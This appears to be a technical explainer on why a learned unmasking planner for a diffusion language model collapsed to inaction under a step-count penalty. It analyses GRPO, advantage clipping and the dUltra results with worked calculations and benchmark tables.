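# Planners that learn to stop acting under efficiency rewards, and the clipping of negative advantages

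## What are a policy gradient, an advantage and an unmasking planner?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, giving the result a score, called the reward, and making behaviour that scored well more likely. Engineers who want the program to be efficient as well as correct often add an efficiency reward, a term that rewards speed or penalizes the use of steps, energy, tokens or tool calls. Programs trained this way sometimes end up not doing their task at all. In *dUltra*, Chen, Ratliff and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to decide which hidden words of a draft a language model fills in at each step. They penalized the network for every step, and it collapsed to filling in none. Training was stable once they discarded every attempt that had scored below average.

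### Learning from better and worse attempts

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here it is always a neural network that takes in a situation s and assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a. A degenerate policy is one that has collapsed to a single trivial behaviour, such as never acting, whatever the input. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy one action at a time. In the cases below, the reward is mostly a single number given at the end of the rollout.

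That number means little on its own. A reward of 1.2 is good if attempts at the same problem usually earn 0.3, and poor if they usually earn 2. The learning rule therefore subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected anyway, and the difference is the advantage, A. Policy-gradient methods then move the network's weights in the direction

g = average over the sampled actions of A × ∇ log π(a | s),

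which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give as the most commonly used form. The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the change of weights that raises the log-probability of the sampled action fastest. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, a negative one reverses the step, and a large advantage of either sign makes a large step. Since the log-probability of a whole rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, a single reward at the end gives every action in the rollout the same A, whether that particular action helped or hurt.

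Schulman and colleagues' method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the baseline. For language models, this network is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the need for it by introducing Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that engineers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods need, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others.

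Suppose we have four attempts at one maths problem. A right answer earns 2 points, and each step subtracts 0.02 points. Chen and colleagues set these rates for maths, though their full reward has other terms.

| Rollout | Answer | Steps | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20 | 1.6 | +1.3 |
| 2 | right | 40 | 1.2 | +0.9 |
| 3 | wrong | 20 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 4 | wrong | 60 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

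The mean reward is 0.3, and the advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. If r̄ is the mean of G rewards, the sum of (r − r̄) over the group is the sum of the rewards minus G × r̄, which is zero because G × r̄ is the sum of the rewards. So the positive advantages in a group equal the negative ones in total size, however good or bad the group was. Four perfect answers of equal speed would all get an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Rollout 2 would have had a negative advantage if the other three rollouts had been right answers that took 20 steps.

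The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the scale but keeps the sum at zero. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the result for rewards of 1 or 0. With a success rate of p, a right answer gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)), so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. For example, if one answer in four is right, it gets +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. If three are right, they get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73.

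On average, the plain update follows the gradient of the average reward. The average reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of probability times reward. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, and ∇π = π × ∇ log π, so the gradient equals the average of reward × ∇ log π over rollouts drawn from the policy. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward leaves this average unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero. GRPO's group mean is not quite constant, since it includes 1/G of the rollout's own reward. This multiplies the average update by (G−1)/G, or 11/12 for dUltra's groups of twelve, but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by a standard deviation that varies from group to group would stop the average update from being proportional to the gradient, so Chen and colleagues leave the division out.

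All of this holds on average, and only when the rollouts come from the current policy (on-policy learning). The gradient estimated from a single batch can point well away from the true gradient.

### Ratio clipping and advantage clipping

Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several updates from one batch. After the first of them the policy has changed, and the rest are off-policy. Schulman and colleagues found that repeating the plain update on the same rollouts often changed the policy destructively. PPO therefore tracks, for each action, the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability at sampling time, and replaces the product ρA with

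min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A),

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. An action with a positive advantage earns credit for becoming up to 20% more probable and none for going further. One with a negative advantage stops earning credit once it is 20% less probable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this device and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

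Ratio clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio ρ further outside the clip range, but it does not bound ρ, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses. At the moment of sampling, ρ is exactly 1 and the update still starts in the ordinary policy-gradient direction. In dUltra, Chen and colleagues take only one update per batch. Reusing a batch would save nothing, because recomputing a rollout's probability would mean running the whole generation process again. Since ρ is 1 at that single update, a ratio clip would have no effect.

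Advantage clipping changes the other factor, the advantage. Before the update, it sets every advantage below a threshold C to zero. With C = 0, the four advantages in the table become +1.3, +0.9, 0 and 0, so the two wrong answers no longer contribute to the update and the advantages no longer sum to zero. PPO's clip would have kept both wrong answers in the update, and each would have made its own actions less likely until their probability had fallen by a fifth.

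### How a masked diffusion model writes

Most language models write from left to right, producing one token (a word or a piece of one) per forward pass through the network. A masked diffusion language model starts with the entire answer hidden, say as 256 copies of a mask symbol. In training, the model receives real text with a random share of the tokens masked and learns to predict the originals (Jazbec, Olausson et al., 2026, *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*). During generation, each forward pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each hidden position. A rule picks which positions to reveal, the model fills them in permanently, and the next pass predicts the remaining ones using the added context. Each pass is a denoising step, and papers report the number of passes as NFE, the number of function evaluations. Revealing eight tokens per pass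 instead of one reduces the number of passes for a 256-token answer from 256 to 32.

A model that reveals eight words at once draws each one separately, so the words may not fit together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-dLLM*, borrow an example in which the model must name a poker hand in two words. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be "high card", "two pair", "full house" or "straight flush". Then "high" has a probability of one quarter in the first position and "house" has a probability of one quarter in the second, so a model that draws both at once will write "high house" one time in sixteen. Twelve of the sixteen combinations it can produce are not real hands. If the model revealed the first word and then ran another pass, the second word would follow from the first and every result would be a real hand. The problem gets worse as more words depend on each other. With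 four equally likely three-word phrases that share no words, only one draw in sixteen would be correct.

Generating text faster therefore makes it less accurate, by an amount that depends on which tokens the model reveals together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with LLaDA, an openly available diffusion model with eight billion parameters. They hid 30% of a worked solution to a geometry problem and had the model restore it in a single pass. The result had no noticeable faults when the gaps were scattered at random, but it was poor when the same share was hidden at the end of the text. One example is weak evidence, but the difference is easy to explain. A scattered gap has known words on both sides, which often determine what belongs there, while the last words of a text depend mostly on one another.

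### The threshold and the planner

Fast-dLLM uses a handwritten rule to decide which positions to reveal. At each pass, it reveals every position whose confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely token, exceeds a threshold (0.9 by default). If no position qualifies, it reveals the most confident one. To support the rule, Wu and colleagues prove that if each of n tokens has a confidence above 1 − ε, and (n + 1) × ε is at most 1, then picking the most likely token in every position at once gives the same text as picking the most likely combination. At a confidence of 0.9, this holds for up to nine tokens. The guarantee does not cover tokens drawn at random.

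On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, LLaDA revealed 3.25 tokens per pass at the default threshold and got 79.2% of answers right, compared with 79.3% at one token per pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the rate to about seven tokens per pass. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed within one or two points of the original model across their benchmarks. That is fair for the text tasks, but on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, the accuracy of a version of LLaDA that reads images fell from 59.2% to 56.6% when decoding was 9.9 times faster. Jazbec and colleagues found that the rule works well when the model fills its answer in short blocks from left to right, but that confidence rules can do worse than revealing positions at random when the model may reveal tokens anywhere in a 256-token answer.

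An unmasking planner is a small network that replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. It gives each hidden token a probability p of being revealed, then makes an independent yes-or-no draw for each (a Bernoulli trial). Chen and colleagues train their planner together with the language model, whose internal representations it takes as input. Jazbec and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only the planner, which is less than 0.01% of the model's size and takes little more than the confidences as input. Both groups train with GRPO.

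Because the planner decides on each token independently, the probability of one pass's decisions is the product of p for each revealed token and 1 − p for each token left hidden. Leaving a token hidden therefore counts as an action too. If the planner computes p by applying a sigmoid to a raw score, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that score is 1 − p for a revealed token and −p for a hidden one. The policy gradient multiplies this derivative by the rollout's advantage A, so at p = 0.1 it pushes the score by 0.9 × A for a revealed token and by −0.1 × A for a hidden one. A rollout with a positive advantage makes all of its decisions more likely, including the decisions to leave tokens hidden, and a rollout with a negative advantage makes them all less likely.

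Because the planner flips a coin for each token, a pass can reveal nothing, which Fast-dLLM's rule prevents. With 32 hidden tokens and p = 0.1 for each, the planner reveals 3.2 tokens per pass on average and reveals none on about 3% of passes. At p = 0.01 it reveals none on about 73% of passes, and at p = 0.001 a given token takes a thousand passes on average to be revealed. Fast-dLLM reveals at least one token per pass, so it never needs more passes than there are tokens. A planner without that minimum can take any number of passes unless a separate limit is set.

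### Inaction that pays and inaction that costs

A robot that is penalized for using energy while it learns to walk can avoid the whole penalty by standing still. Suppose it earns a point per metre and loses a point per unit of energy. A beginner that flails, covers one metre and uses five units scores −4, while one that does nothing scores 0, so the penalty rewards inaction. If the robot stops moving, learning may be working as designed, because standing still scores better than anything the beginner has tried, even if a skilled walker would score far more than 0.

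For the planner, by contrast, doing nothing does not end the task, and the penalty keeps growing. At a fiftieth of a point per step, revealing a 256-token answer one token at a time incurs a penalty of 5.12 points, more than twice the reward for a right answer, and a planner that reveals nothing scores even lower. To penalize delay, Jazbec and colleagues instead multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the planner uses up its allowed steps, and they cut off rollouts that exceed the limit. Answers with tokens still hidden then receive little or no reward.

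A cost term that rewards inaction is enough to explain a collapse, but if the term penalizes inaction, the cause must be either another part of the reward, since slower generation can also produce better text, or how the updates change the coins.

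## What happened when the dUltra planner was trained without clipping?

The dUltra planner stopped revealing tokens even though every extra pass lowered its reward. It could reveal them before reinforcement learning began, because Chen and colleagues had first trained it to imitate Fast-dLLM's threshold rule. The unclipped updates then drove its probabilities of revealing any token towards zero.

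### The planner before reinforcement learning

The language model in dUltra is LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a version of LLaDA tuned to follow instructions. In each forward pass, it computes a vector for every position, called the hidden representation, and turns that vector into probabilities for the token at that position. dUltra also feeds these vectors into a second branch, the planner head, which has one transformer block of the same design as LLaDA's and a final layer that gives each position the single score that goes into the sigmoid. The transformer block lets the score of one token depend on the tokens around it, even though the draws are independent. At each pass, the planner can choose only among the leftmost 32 hidden tokens, or the leftmost 128 in a second set of models, and this number is called the block size.

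Chen and colleagues found that a randomly initialised head can reveal far too many tokens per pass. If its scores start near zero, for example, each token has about a one-half probability of being revealed, so about half of the block appears in the first pass. This causes clashes between words, and every rollout in a group is fast but bad. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some rollout, so it has no slower, better attempts to learn from. In the later collapse, by contrast, the planner revealed too few tokens.

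To avoid this, Chen and colleagues pre-trained the head on Fast-dLLM's decisions. Given a partly hidden text, the head predicted for each hidden token whether Fast-dLLM would reveal it now. Fast-dLLM leaves most tokens hidden in any one pass, so a head that always predicted "leave hidden" would usually be right. To correct for this, they weighted the revealed tokens by the ratio of tokens left hidden to tokens revealed. If Fast-dLLM reveals 4 tokens out of 32, each of the 4 counts seven times as much as a token left hidden.

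The weighting also raises the planner's probabilities wherever it is unsure. If the head could not tell the four tokens from the other 28, the best probability to give each token would be one eighth without the weights and one half with them. So any bias left by the pre-training was probably towards revealing too much.

The hidden representations may not be an ideal input for the planner. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (Sakurai, Xu and Yoon, 2026) compared inputs for planners of under a million parameters, which were trained to imitate good decoding decisions while LLaDA was left unchanged. Planners given only hidden representations needed substantially more passes to reach a given accuracy than planners given only the model's confidence. Using both worked best at high accuracy. To keep 98% of LLaDA's one-token-at-a-time accuracy on GSM8K, the combined planner needed 42.1 passes and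 the confidence-only planner needed 52.9. The paper did not test dUltra's planner, which is much larger and learns together with the language model, and so may extract more from the hidden representations.

### The reward and the update

Chen and colleagues present the reward as a sum of three parts, for correctness, speed and a high score from a teacher model. Their appendix adds a fourth, a small reward for correct formatting. The weighted terms are as follows.

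| Term | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 for a right answer | 3.0 if the program passes every test, −0.15 for most runtime errors |
| Format | 0.5 for a final answer in a LaTeX box | up to 1.0 for a properly marked code block |
| Speed | −1/50 per step | −1/500 per step |
| Teacher | average log-likelihood per token | average log-likelihood per token |

The teacher is a conventional left-to-right model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math for maths and Qwen2.5-Coder for code. It computes the probability of each token in the finished text given the tokens before it. The term is meant to discourage the incoherent text that comes from revealing dependent words together. Its highest possible value is zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A text whose tokens typically have a 50% probability under the teacher gets −0.69, and one whose tokens typically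 have a 90% probability gets −0.11. The 0.59-point difference is worth about 29 steps on maths or 294 on code.

The teacher term can also include an entropy bonus, which would reward the student model for keeping its outputs varied. Chen and colleagues set the bonus's weight to zero after finding no significant difference in performance when they changed it.

For each question, dUltra samples 12 rollouts and multiplies each rollout's advantage by the log-probability of the planner's choices of positions and the language model's choices of tokens. The same advantage therefore trains both networks. dUltra divides the loss by the number of rollouts and the length of the text, but not by the number of passes. If a token is open to selection for 41 passes and is revealed in the last one, it adds 41 planner decisions to the update, 40 of them to leave the token hidden.

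Before the update, the clipping rule sets every advantage below C to zero. The group mean still includes the discarded rollouts, so a failed rollout lowers the mean and raises the advantages of the successful ones, but its own decisions don't contribute to the update. With C = 0, the rule ignores every rollout that did worse than average, though Chen and colleagues describe it as ignoring those that did significantly worse. For example, if all 12 answers to a maths question are right and equally well written, and they take 21 steps on average, an answer that took 22 steps has an advantage of −0.02 and drops out of the update.

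### Training with and without the clip

Chen and colleagues compared training at C = 0 with training without clipping, where C is set to minus infinity and every advantage is left unchanged. They report that without clipping, training quickly became unstable, the average number of steps rose to extreme values, and the planner ended up never revealing tokens. They attribute the failure to the negative advantages, which they think punished good decisions along with bad ones. With C = 0, training stayed stable and the number of steps fell while task performance held up. In the clipped training on GSM8K, the rewards for correctness, speed and teacher likelihood all rose, and speed improved rapidly at the start.

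The collapsed planner scored very poorly on its own reward. For a 256-token answer with a block size of 32 and the same probability p for every token in the block, finishing at p = 0.1 takes about 110 passes on average, which lowers the reward on maths by 2.2 points. At p = 0.01 it takes about 1,100 passes and lowers the reward by 22 points, while a correct, properly boxed answer adds only 2.5. A higher score from the teacher could not plausibly make up the difference.

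As long as any token is hidden, the published algorithm runs the model, computes the probabilities, draws a yes or no for each token, and adds one to the step count. It has no maximum number of passes and no special rule for a pass in which every draw is "no". Such a pass leaves the text unchanged, so the next one gives much the same probabilities, apart from any effect of the timestep, which the planner also receives as an input. If the probabilities were exactly zero, the loop would never end and there would be no finished text to score. "Never reveals" must therefore mean either that the probabilities became extremely small or that the software stopped rollouts at a limit that the published algorithm leaves out. With Fast-dLLM's fallback, a collapsed planner would have been slow but would have finished every answer within 256 passes.

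The contrast between the two runs is stark and concerns the training process itself, so it is direct evidence that clipping can prevent this collapse. But Chen and colleagues do not state which task they used for the comparison or how many random seeds they ran. Unstable training can succeed with one seed and fail with another, so the number of runs matters more here than it would for a small difference in accuracy.

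The two settings Chen and colleagues discuss are also extremes, since one keeps every negative advantage and the other keeps none. A threshold of −1 would have dropped only the worst rollouts and shown whether those caused the problem. The instructions for their released code give 0.1 as the default threshold and APPS, a set of programming problems, as the default task, so they may have trained some models with a rule slightly stricter than C = 0. An advantage of 0.1 corresponds to being five steps faster than average on maths and 50 steps faster on code.

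Clipping at zero also makes the updates smaller, because it removes half of the total size of the advantages in each group. The smaller updates are unlikely to be the whole reason clipping kept training stable, because Chen and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were. Halving all the gradients would therefore leave the size of the steps almost unchanged. An unclipped run with a lower learning rate would have been a simple way to check this.

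### Results of the trained models

Chen and colleagues trained a maths model on GSM8K's training questions, then trained it further on APPS to get a coding model. They compared both with Fast-dLLM and with dParallel and d3LLM, two methods that fine-tune a diffusion model on outputs generated in advance so that it can reveal more tokens at once. MATH500 is a set of harder maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of steps at a block size of 32. For dUltra, the first two rows use the maths model and the last two use the coding model.

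| Benchmark | dUltra | Fast-dLLM | dParallel | d3LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.29%, 21.21 | 77.56%, 57.26 | 77.10%, 28.47 | 72.50%, 25.79 |
| MATH500 | 35.52%, 33.20 | 37.20%, 77.12 | 31.80%, 35.21 | 32.60%, 32.04 |
| HumanEval | 35.85%, 24.29 | 33.54%, 62.65 | 31.71%, 30.68 | 37.20%, 33.41 |
| MBPP | 37.04%, 19.78 | 37.80%, 50.04 | 36.20%, 22.77 | 33.20%, 32.26 |

dUltra takes fewer than half as many steps as Fast-dLLM on all four benchmarks. Its accuracy is higher on GSM8K and HumanEval and slightly lower on MATH500 and MBPP. The dUltra figures are averages over five rounds of testing, because the planner's draws are random. This reduces the noise in measuring a finished model but doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the model again. With a block size of 128, the maths model needs only 16.38 steps on GSM8K, and its accuracy drops to 77.65%.

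These results show that training with the clip can produce a useful model, but they do not measure the clip's effect. Fast-dLLM applies a fixed rule to LLaDA without further training, while dUltra adds training on GSM8K questions, a teacher, a planner and the clip all at once. The natural comparison would be a model trained without the clip, but the planner collapsed when trained that way.

Most of the gain in speed seems to come from changes in the language model. Chen and colleagues also replaced the planner in the trained maths model with Fast-dLLM's threshold rule. On GSM8K this combination took 15.31 steps, compared with 57.26 for Fast-dLLM on the original LLaDA, and got 75.44% right. Training had evidently made the language model confident about many more tokens at a time. With its planner, the trained model took 21.21 steps and was nearly six points more accurate than with the rule.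 The difference is larger on MBPP, where accuracy was 37.04% in 19.78 steps with the planner and 20.40% in 12.18 steps with the rule. The successful planner was therefore more cautious than the threshold rule applied to the same model. Part of its advantage in accuracy may come from the extra steps, and the language model had learned to work with the planner, not the rule.

Step counts also leave out the planner's own running time. Chen and colleagues call this overhead small. Sakurai and colleagues timed planners of several sizes on LLaDA and found that one with 300 million parameters made each pass 8% to 39% slower, depending on prompt length and how much earlier computation the system could reuse. A single transformer block in a model of LLaDA's size has roughly 200 million parameters, so dUltra's overhead could be similar. At 39%, its 21.21 steps on GSM8K would take as long as 29.5 steps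 without a planner. That would still be about half of Fast-dLLM's time, but no faster than dParallel.

### How far the trained planner departs from left-to-right order

In the two examples that Chen and colleagues plotted, one from GSM8K and one from HumanEval, the planner mostly revealed tokens from left to right, although it could reveal them anywhere in a block of 128. The maths solution had only small deviations from this order. For instance, the planner sometimes revealed "Step" and the colon after it one pass before the number between them. The program had visible jumps, with the function's signature, words such as "for" and "if", and return statements appearing before the code around them.

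In *From Interface to Inference* (July 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the released coding model with a block size of 128 on all of HumanEval and MBPP. They kept the trained language model fixed and changed only the rule for revealing tokens, generating up to 64 programs per problem with each rule. They then compared these programs with ones the same model wrote when it always had to reveal the leftmost hidden token.

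They replaced the variable names in each program with placeholders, then parsed it into a tree of its loops, branches, assignments and other parts. To get the similarity of two programs, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other by the size of the larger tree, and subtracted the result from one. Each program's score is its similarity to the closest match among the left-to-right programs for the same problem. The columns for valid programs include all programs that Python could parse, and the columns for correct programs include only those that passed the tests.

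| Rule for revealing tokens | HumanEval, valid | HumanEval, correct | MBPP, valid | MBPP, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dUltra's planner | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Least uncertain position first (entropy) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Most confident position first | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Random position | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

The planner's programs resemble left-to-right output more than the confidence rule's programs do, but slightly less than the entropy rule's. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning when to reveal tokens may not be enough to get a diffusion model away from left-to-right writing. They attribute this to the fixed positions. A model may strongly predict that a program needs the line "return False" somewhere, but if that line could go in any of five places, its probability at each one is low, and the model fills in the next obvious word instead.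 They caution that they could not test every learned planner, because some have not been released.

The very low scores for random order on valid programs exaggerate the contrast. Among correct programs, random order scores 0.81 to 0.86, because a short exercise has a limited number of solutions. The language model also always chose its most likely word when run with the planner, but its word choices were slightly random under the other rules, which could account for part of the difference between them. The comparison is also between finished programs, so a planner could reveal the parts in a different order and still score close to 1 if it ended with the same code. Chen and colleagues' two plots make that less likely, but they cover only two texts.

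Kim and colleagues did not retrain the planner, so their test does not verify the collapse. It does show that successful training produced fairly ordinary behaviour, close to writing from left to right several tokens at a time. The pre-trained planner was already near this behaviour when the unclipped updates pushed it towards revealing nothing.

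## Why would a planner that is paid for speed stop acting?

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations of why their planner collapsed despite the speed term. When describing their method, they suppose that many rollouts with low advantages were too cautious. In their example, the language model could safely have filled in five tokens in one pass, but the planner revealed only three. The rollout gets a low advantage because it was slower than necessary, and the update then makes all of its reveals less likely, including the three that were right. When discussing their results, they say that negative advantages from poor rollouts can dominate the gradient and make the planner too cautious.

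The paper only compares training with the clip to training without it. The result fits both explanations, because the clip removes every negative advantage at once. But the published update is simple enough to check by hand in small cases. The calculations below analyze that update and do not measure a trained planner. They mostly assume a single constant probability p, whereas the real planner gives each token its own probability at each pass.

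### What a penalty on a slow rollout does

Take one hidden token that the planner reveals at pass K. It left the token hidden K − 1 times and then revealed it, so the log-probability of its decisions is (K − 1) × log(1 − p) + log p. Each decision to wait contributes −p to the derivative with respect to the planner's raw score (the logit), and the reveal contributes 1 − p. The total is

(1 − p) − (K − 1) × p = 1 − Kp.

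The average waiting time is 1/p passes, so the total is positive when the token is revealed sooner than average and negative when it is revealed later. At p = 0.1, the total is +0.6 for a token revealed at pass 4 and −1.5 for one revealed at pass 25. The update multiplies this total by the rollout's advantage, so there are four cases, depending on the sign of each.

| | Sooner than average (K < 1/p) | Later than average (K > 1/p) |
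|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | p rises | p falls |
| Negative advantage | p falls | p rises |

A slow rollout with a negative advantage makes the planner faster. The penalty discourages the reveal at pass K, as Chen and colleagues say, but it also discourages every decision to wait, and in a slow rollout the combined effect on those decisions is larger.

If the rollouts in a group differ only in speed, the result is stronger still. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the 1 in 1 − Kp cancels and the group's total push is −p times the sum of A × K. When each step costs c points, a rollout's advantage is −c × (K − K̄), where K̄ is the group's average, and the total becomes

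c × p × the sum of (K − K̄)².

With one token, the speed term cannot slow the planner down, even after repeated bad luck, because a sum of squares is never negative.

### The example with five tokens

With five tokens, the result depends on p. If all five share one logit, the three reveals contribute 3 × (1 − p) and the two waits contribute −2p, so the net push is the advantage times (3 − 5p). With an advantage of −1, the push is −1.5 at p = 0.3, zero at p = 0.6 and +1 at p = 0.8. The penalty slows the planner down only if p is below 0.6.

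But a planner with p below 0.6 reveals fewer than three of the five tokens on average. Revealing three was therefore fast for that planner, even though the language model could have handled more, and the update depends only on the planner's own average. If the whole rollout was still slow, it must have lost time in other passes, and the penalty on those passes usually pushes p up.

There is an exception, because the slowest token sets the number of passes. Suppose p is 0.2 and the planner reveals four tokens at pass 2 and the fifth at pass 12. Revealing five tokens takes 10.7 passes on average at this probability, so the rollout is slow even though most of its tokens came early. Adding up 1 − Kp over the five tokens gives 5 − 0.2 × 20 = +1, so a negative advantage pushes the planner towards waiting, and the explanation holds for rollouts like this one. But the unclipped update follows the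 average reward, and a higher p means fewer passes on average, so across many rollouts these late tokens add noise to the update without giving it a steady direction.

The real planner scores each token separately, so a penalty can make good reveals less likely even when the net push on the logits is upwards. Suppose the planner had given the three revealed tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.4. Before scaling by the learning rate, an advantage of −1 lowers the logit of each revealed token by 0.1 and raises the logit of each of the other two by 0.4. The decrease is smallest for tokens the planner was already confident about revealing.

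Penalties of this kind have side effects in other settings. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studied GRPO on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that penalizing wrong answers to maths problems could also make right answers less likely, or leave their likelihood almost unchanged. Training improved when a modified method reduced the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that were most responsible for this effect. This supports the general idea that penalizing a whole rollout also penalizes the good decisions in it. But the result is about word choice, and it doesn't explain why penalizing slowness would make a planner slower.

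### What a fast failure does

Poor rollouts can dominate the gradient only through the decisions their advantages multiply, because the negative and positive advantages in every group are equal in total size. In one example, four rollouts at p = 0.2 each have a single token to reveal. A right answer earns 2 points, and each pass subtracts 0.1 points.

| Pass K | Answer | Reward | Advantage | 1 − Kp | Push on the logit |
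|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | −0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.72 |
| 3 | right | 1.7 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.28 |
| 7 | right | 1.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 |
| 8 | right | 1.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.12 |

The pushes add up to −0.68, nearly all of it from the failure, so p falls. Without the failure, the three right answers would have advantages of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and the total push would be +0.28. One hasty mistake therefore reverses the direction of the update. It also turns the advantages of the two slow answers from negative to positive, so they add to the push towards waiting.

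A slow failure has the opposite effect. If the wrong answer had come at pass 12, the total would have been +2.62. So poor rollouts make the planner cautious only when they are mostly fast, and a few slow failures can outweigh many fast ones.

Jazbec and colleagues trained a similar planner without advantage clipping. In one version they subtracted a step penalty from the reward, much as dUltra does, and the planner collapsed in the opposite direction, revealing everything at once. It had started from scratch, when whole groups of answers were wrong and the faster wrong answers got positive advantages. Negative advantages were present throughout, which is some evidence that they do not lead to inaction by themselves and that the direction of collapse depends on which rollouts receive them.

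There is good reason to expect fast failures in dUltra. The pre-trained planner already produced fairly good answers, and revealing dependent tokens together is a common cause of errors. dUltra also sampled words at a temperature of 0.1, so the language model nearly always picked its most likely token. Most differences between two attempts at the same question must therefore start with the planner's choices. If the attempt that revealed more tokens at once failed, lowering p is a reasonable response.

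The size of the rewards adds to the effect. On maths, a right answer earns as much as saving 100 passes. If 11 of 12 answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −1.83 from correctness alone, while taking five fewer passes raises a right answer's advantage over another right answer's by only 0.1. Correctness will therefore usually decide which way p moves in groups with both right and wrong answers, and speed has a clear influence mainly when the answers are all right or all wrong.

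### Why p did not settle at a slower but useful value

Fast failures can explain why the planner became slower, but they should stop mattering once it is slow enough. When it reveals about one token per pass, hardly any tokens clash, and its remaining mistakes have little to do with speed. But the speed penalty keeps growing as the planner slows down. A 256-token answer with 32 candidates per pass takes roughly 11/p passes, so lowering p from 0.05 to 0.025 adds about 220 passes. On maths, this reduces the reward by 4.4 points, which is more than the reward for a right answer. On code, the reward doesn't fall by that much until p drops from 0.005 to 0.0025.

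The correction also grows as p falls. For a single token, the speed term pushes the logit up by c × (1 − p)/p per rollout on average. At maths rates, this is 0.18 at p = 0.1 and about 2 at p = 0.01. Under the published update, a planner that became far too slow should therefore speed up again. Something must have weakened or overpowered this correction, and there are several possible causes.

#### The teacher's preference for slow decoding

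Chen and colleagues note that the collapsed planner earns a high distillation reward because it samples so slowly. This can explain part of the decline, but the gain soon runs out. With 32 candidates and p = 0.01, only about 15% of the passes that reveal any tokens reveal more than one, and at p = 0.001 only 1.5% do. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 can therefore hardly improve the text, but it increases the average number of passes tenfold.

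The teacher term is never above zero, so a planner could get the best possible teacher score by leaving the text unfinished. This would happen if the planner revealed nothing and the training software cut off long rollouts, removed the mask symbols before scoring and gave empty text a score of zero. This is speculation, but the released code could show whether the software works this way.

#### Sampling noise

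Twelve rollouts give only a rough estimate of the gradient, so a run of unlucky batches could push p down. For one token, the variance of 1 − Kp is 1 − p. If 256 tokens share a logit at p = 0.1, the sum for one rollout has a standard deviation of about 15, so a single rollout with an advantage of ±1 can move the logit a long way in either direction. This noise persists as p falls, as long as rollouts run to the end, because a smaller p means more decisions. In a task with only one yes-or-no decision, the variance would be p × (1 − p), which goes to zero as p does.

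Noise can make a policy settle on a worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes when a rare action comes up. They set the baseline to −1, so both actions looked better than expected, and choosing either one raised its probability. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action, with the highest rate at the largest step size. A policy that happens to choose badly a few times becomes more likely to do so again, and so tries the better action less and less often.

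In that work, though, negative advantages protect the policy. Chung and colleagues also compared a higher and a lower baseline that gave equally noisy gradients in a three-action problem. The higher baseline produces more negative advantages, which make the policy less likely to repeat the action it just took. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, while some runs with the lower one did not. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise links the benefit of a baseline to committing less aggressively to the sampled action. It also shows that the natural gradient can reliably reach the best policy when the baseline is the expected reward. By this reasoning, removing negative advantages should have made dUltra's planner more likely to collapse, but it made collapse less likely.

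dUltra differs in important ways from the case Chung and colleagues analyze. Their proofs concern a single choice with an immediate reward, and include a convergence result for the plain gradient. dUltra's optimizer, AdamW, follows neither the plain nor the natural gradient. It takes steps of normal size even when gradients are consistently small, so noise could carry the planner further than the plain update would. But there is no obvious reason for noise alone to push the planner toward inaction. If noise were the main cause, we would expect the planner to end some unclipped runs by revealing everything at once.

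#### The number of terms in long rollouts

The extra weight that dUltra gives long rollouts does not seem to cause the slowness. dUltra does not divide a rollout's loss by its number of passes, so long rollouts have more influence, and a long success pushes p down strongly. But a long success has a positive advantage, so clipping keeps it, and training with clipping was stable.

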